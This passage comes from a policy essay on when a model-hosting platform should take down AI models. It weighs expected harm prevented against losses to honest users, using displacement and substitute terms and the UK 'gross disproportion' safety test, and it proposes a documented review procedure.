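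In the second case, each of five capable actors has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe with the model. After a takedown, only 1 per cent of such people fail to find a copy, and half of those have a good substitute. The takedown therefore has about a 1 in 400 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Since a catastrophe does a million units of harm, the expected benefit is about 2,500 units, more than three times the benefit in the first case.

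In the third case, 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The takedown stops 150 of them, which gives it about a 1 in 670 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the novices and the capable actors used the same model, the novices would account for only 2 per cent of the expected catastrophic harm but 38 per cent of the part that the takedown would prevent.

The percentage cut in harm equals *d* × (1 − *s*), regardless of how many people there are or how much harm they do. A very small percentage cut in an extreme harm can therefore be worth more than a large percentage cut in a common one.

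### Changing the two most important assumptions

Taking down a model has no benefit against capable actors if all of them find a copy, or if everyone who doesn't find one has an equally good substitute. The table changes only *d* and *s* from the second case.

| Share who fail to get the model (*d*) | No substitutes (*s* = 0) | Half have one (*s* = 0.5) | Nine in ten have one (*s* = 0.9) | All have one (*s* = 1) |
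|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

If half of those who miss out have a substitute, the benefit falls below the 750 units of the first case once *d* drops below 0.3 per cent. Nobody could tell from the behaviour of five people whether *d* was 0.3 or 1 per cent.

The estimate for casual abusers is less fragile. If *d* is anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent and *s* from 20 to 80 per cent, the benefit lies between 100 and 2,000 units. This range is wide but excludes zero, and a platform could narrow it using its own records.

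The formula also assumes that the people a takedown stops are as dangerous as the rest of their group. Among five capable actors, the one who can't find a copy is probably the least competent. If that person's chance of success were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the benefit would fall from 2,500 units to 250. But someone who can't find a copy is probably also bad at finding substitutes, which would make *s* lower.

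### Why guesses about rare events can justify almost anything

Errors in the five terms multiply. If each term could be three times too high or too low, the estimated benefit could be 243 times too high or too low. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, an error of a factor of 12 would not be unusual.

For a catastrophe, *q* and *h* come almost entirely from judgement, and a large enough *h* can make up for any tiny probability. Suppose somebody claims that deleting a recipe-writing model has a one in a billion chance of saving all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected benefit would be eight lives, which sounds like a good reason to delete it, but the same argument would justify deleting almost anything on the platform.

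The same reasoning would also justify keeping almost any model available. Suppose a takedown stops 10,000 honest researchers from using a model, and each had a one in a million chance of using it to prevent a catastrophe. The expected loss is 10,000 units, more than double the benefit of the three invented cases combined. The one in a million figure is a guess, but it has no less evidence behind it than the guess about novices.

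Experiments can't measure probabilities this small. If nobody succeeds in *n* independent attempts, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of success is below 3/*n*. Establishing that a novice's chance is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take around 300,000 failed attempts, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 participants.

Safety regulators have the same difficulty. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument for omitting a precaution, and it expects companies to check how much the result changes under different assumptions.

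A platform should have four kinds of evidence before it relies on an estimate of catastrophic harm to justify a costly takedown:

1. A specific account of who would use the model, and which step of an attack it would help them with.
2. A test in which people like them do better with this model than with the best alternative.
3. A test showing that such people often fail to find another copy, or lose a lot of time looking.
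4. A check that the decision stays the same when somebody replaces each unmeasured number with another plausible one.

The second and third matter most because they bear on *s* and *d*, either of which can reduce the benefit to zero. Neither requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The timed search for a harmless model, suggested earlier, would provide the third.

Many estimates will fail the fourth check. When one does, the risk of a catastrophe may still justify a minor, reversible step, but it is too uncertain to justify taking a popular model away from millions of people. A platform that has only hours before copies spread could disable downloads for two weeks while it looks for better evidence, and restore them if it finds none.

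### The gross disproportion test

Even with good estimates, someone must still decide how far the costs of a precaution may exceed its benefits. British safety law has an answer that dates from a coal mining case. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr.

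In the 1949 case, the Court of Appeal explained that "reasonably practicable" required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. He could omit a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

HSE still uses this test, which it explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). It would obviously be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE has no formula for cases in between.

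*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats rules of thumb that a former head of the Health and Safety Executive suggested at a public inquiry in the 1980s. For risks to workers, the costs of a safety measure could be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, they could be about twice the benefits if the risk was low and about ten times if it was high.

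Suppose one model served all three invented groups, so that taking it down would prevent 4,750 units of harm, and that honest users would lose the equivalent of 6,000 units. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour leaving the model up, but under the gross disproportion test the platform should remove it, because their loss is only about 1.3 times the harm prevented.

But if every capable actor could find a copy and every novice had a substitute, the benefit would be only 750 units and the costs would be eight times as large. That ratio is acceptable only under the most demanding rule of thumb.

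The test can require a precaution that only partly works. HSE accepts that bringing old equipment up to modern standards may cost too much, but a partial upgrade may still be necessary. Removing an add-on model that makes sexual images of one actress is a similar case. Removal may prevent only a few per cent of the harm, but it takes a moderator a few minutes and barely affects honest users, so the existence of another copy on an archive site is a weak reason to leave the model up.

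The test doesn't require a precaution that has no real effect, however easy it is to take. If the same platform hosts two equally good and equally visible copies of a model, deleting one achieves nothing until somebody deletes the other.

HSE's rules on transferred risk also suit displacement. If a factory installs a fan that blows fumes out of the building, HSE subtracts the added risk to the neighbours from the benefit to the workers. The term *s* likewise subtracts the harm that users do after they move to another site. If a precaution creates a new kind of hazard, HSE treats it separately and requires the company to control it too. A platform whose takedown sends people to files infected with malware should therefore warn users about those files and report them to their hosts. HSE would reject a precaution if the new risk, even when properly controlled, was greater than the risk the precaution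 prevented.

Some lawyers think the test is too strict. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court that called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking only whether a precaution is proportionate. Nail's law firm had proposed almost exactly that wording to the taskforce.

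The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and aimed to do so by the end of 2026. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that the wider reforms were running late that September, when an outside assessment found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Under a plain proportionality test, the takedown that cost 6,000 units to prevent 4,750 would be much harder to defend.

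### Whether the test suits a host or an authority

The gross disproportion test comes from workplace safety law, so applying it to AI models is only an analogy. That law starts from the principle, stated in the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, that "those who create risks are responsible for managing them". A mine owner sends people underground and profits from their work, so it seems fair to make the owner pay for precautions even when they cost somewhat more than they are worth.

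The closest equivalent is a developer who releases a dangerous model, or someone who modifies one for abuse. A platform that runs an undressing tool on its own machines is also close, because it provides the service that does the harm. A platform that only stores files others upload has a weaker connection to the harm, although it makes the files easier to find and may profit from the traffic.

The bigger difference is in who bears the cost. ONR counts only the costs that fall on the company responsible for the risk. It excludes costs that one nuclear site's decision creates for a neighbouring site with a different owner. Applied literally to a takedown, this rule would include the platform's staff time and lost income but exclude the losses of a hospital or researcher who loses the model. Nearly every takedown would then seem to cost little. A platform that borrows the test should add honest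 users' losses to its own.

For the same reason, a platform should not copy HSE's rule for choosing between precautions. HSE expects a company to choose the option that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is reasonable when the company pays for the precaution, but when the burden falls on honest users, it is fairer to choose the mildest measure that achieves most of the benefit.

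A public authority that orders a takedown usually didn't create the risk, and its order can impose costs on people who didn't create it either. It therefore has less reason to favour precaution even when the costs exceed the benefits, as long as they aren't grossly disproportionate. It should normally have to show that the expected benefits exceed the costs, and keep the stricter gross disproportion test for orders against people who made or promoted a model for abuse.

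An authority can also look beyond a single company. ONR may consider the wider public interest, the protection of vulnerable groups and risks that arise elsewhere. An authority deciding whether to take down a model should likewise ask where the model's users would go. It may be able to act against several sites at once, which would lower *s* as well as raise *d*.

### A procedure for deciding

**1. Recording the threat model.** Before acting, the platform should write down its answers to the four questions about each harm, give a range for each term in the formula, and say whether the range comes from data or judgement. The record should also list the options the platform rejected. ONR expects nuclear companies to document every option they considered, including partial measures and combinations.

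**2. The mildest adequate measure.** The platform should estimate the benefit of each milder measure, and the loss to honest users, in the same way as for removal. Suppose that removing an image-editing model would prevent 1,000 units of harm and cause honest users 800 units of loss, while ending hosted use would prevent 850 units of harm and cause 100 units of loss. Removal would prevent only 150 more units of harm and cause 700 more units of loss, so the platform should end hosted use and leave the files up.

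A platform can take a temporary measure before choosing a permanent one. ONR points out that a quick, simple step can reduce a risk early while a company prepares a more complete one. For example, a platform could hide a model from search on the first day and decide a week later whether to remove it.

**3. The platform should choose what it will measure before it acts.** It should also collect several weeks of figures first, unless the harm is too urgent, in which case it can use past records.

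| Indicator | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of misuse | The total harm | Reports fall if abusers move to a site where victims can't complain |
| Searches for the model | How many people are still looking | News of the takedown can attract people who had never heard of the model |
| Reappearing copies and their downloads | *d* | Renamed and private copies are hard to count |
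| Use of substitutes | *s* | Similar models may have been growing more popular anyway |

Suppose a model had 1,000 downloads a week before its removal, and other known copies had 200. If downloads of the copies rise to 900 while downloads of similar models that stayed up don't change, about 700 of the original 1,000 have moved to a copy. The other 300 are an upper limit on the number lost, because some of those users will have found copies the platform doesn't know about. Most downloaders are probably honest, so the platform should treat 30 per cent as a rough guide to *d* for misusers, which will be too high if misusers are more persistent than other users.

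Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for these indicators to measure, so for that harm the platform should repeat the timed search every few months and check whether an equally capable model has become available.

**4. The platform should decide in advance when it will review the takedown and what would make it restore the model.** HSE supports stronger controls when good evidence shows that a hazard is more dangerous than people thought, and accepts weaker ones when it proves less dangerous. The platform should be equally willing to tighten or loosen a takedown as the evidence changes.

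In its *Post-Implementation Review of Nuclear Installations Regulations* (2026), the British energy department (DESNZ) asked whether existing rules had had unintended consequences and whether less onerous ones could achieve the same aims. The review can ask the same about a takedown, including whether it led users to stockpile models or move to worse sites, and whether a measure such as hiding the model could achieve the same aims.

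For a popular general-purpose model, a platform might set a review after 90 days and restore the model if any of these conditions holds:

- At least 80 per cent of the lost downloads have moved to other copies.
- An equally capable model is easy to get and the platform has no plan to remove it.
- A milder measure would now achieve most of the benefit.

The 90 days and 80 per cent are only examples. A platform that expects a catastrophe might accept a much smaller effect, provided it has evidence that the takedown is stopping or delaying the few people it is worried about.

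These conditions would be wrong for a model that has almost no lawful use. If a deepfake model of an actress survives on an archive site, putting it back on the main platform would help more people abuse her and benefit hardly anyone. The platform should restore such a model only if it misjudged what the model does.

The platform should also name the person responsible for the review. If nobody has done it by the deadline, the platform should automatically restore a general-purpose model, so that a temporary takedown doesn't become permanent through neglect.
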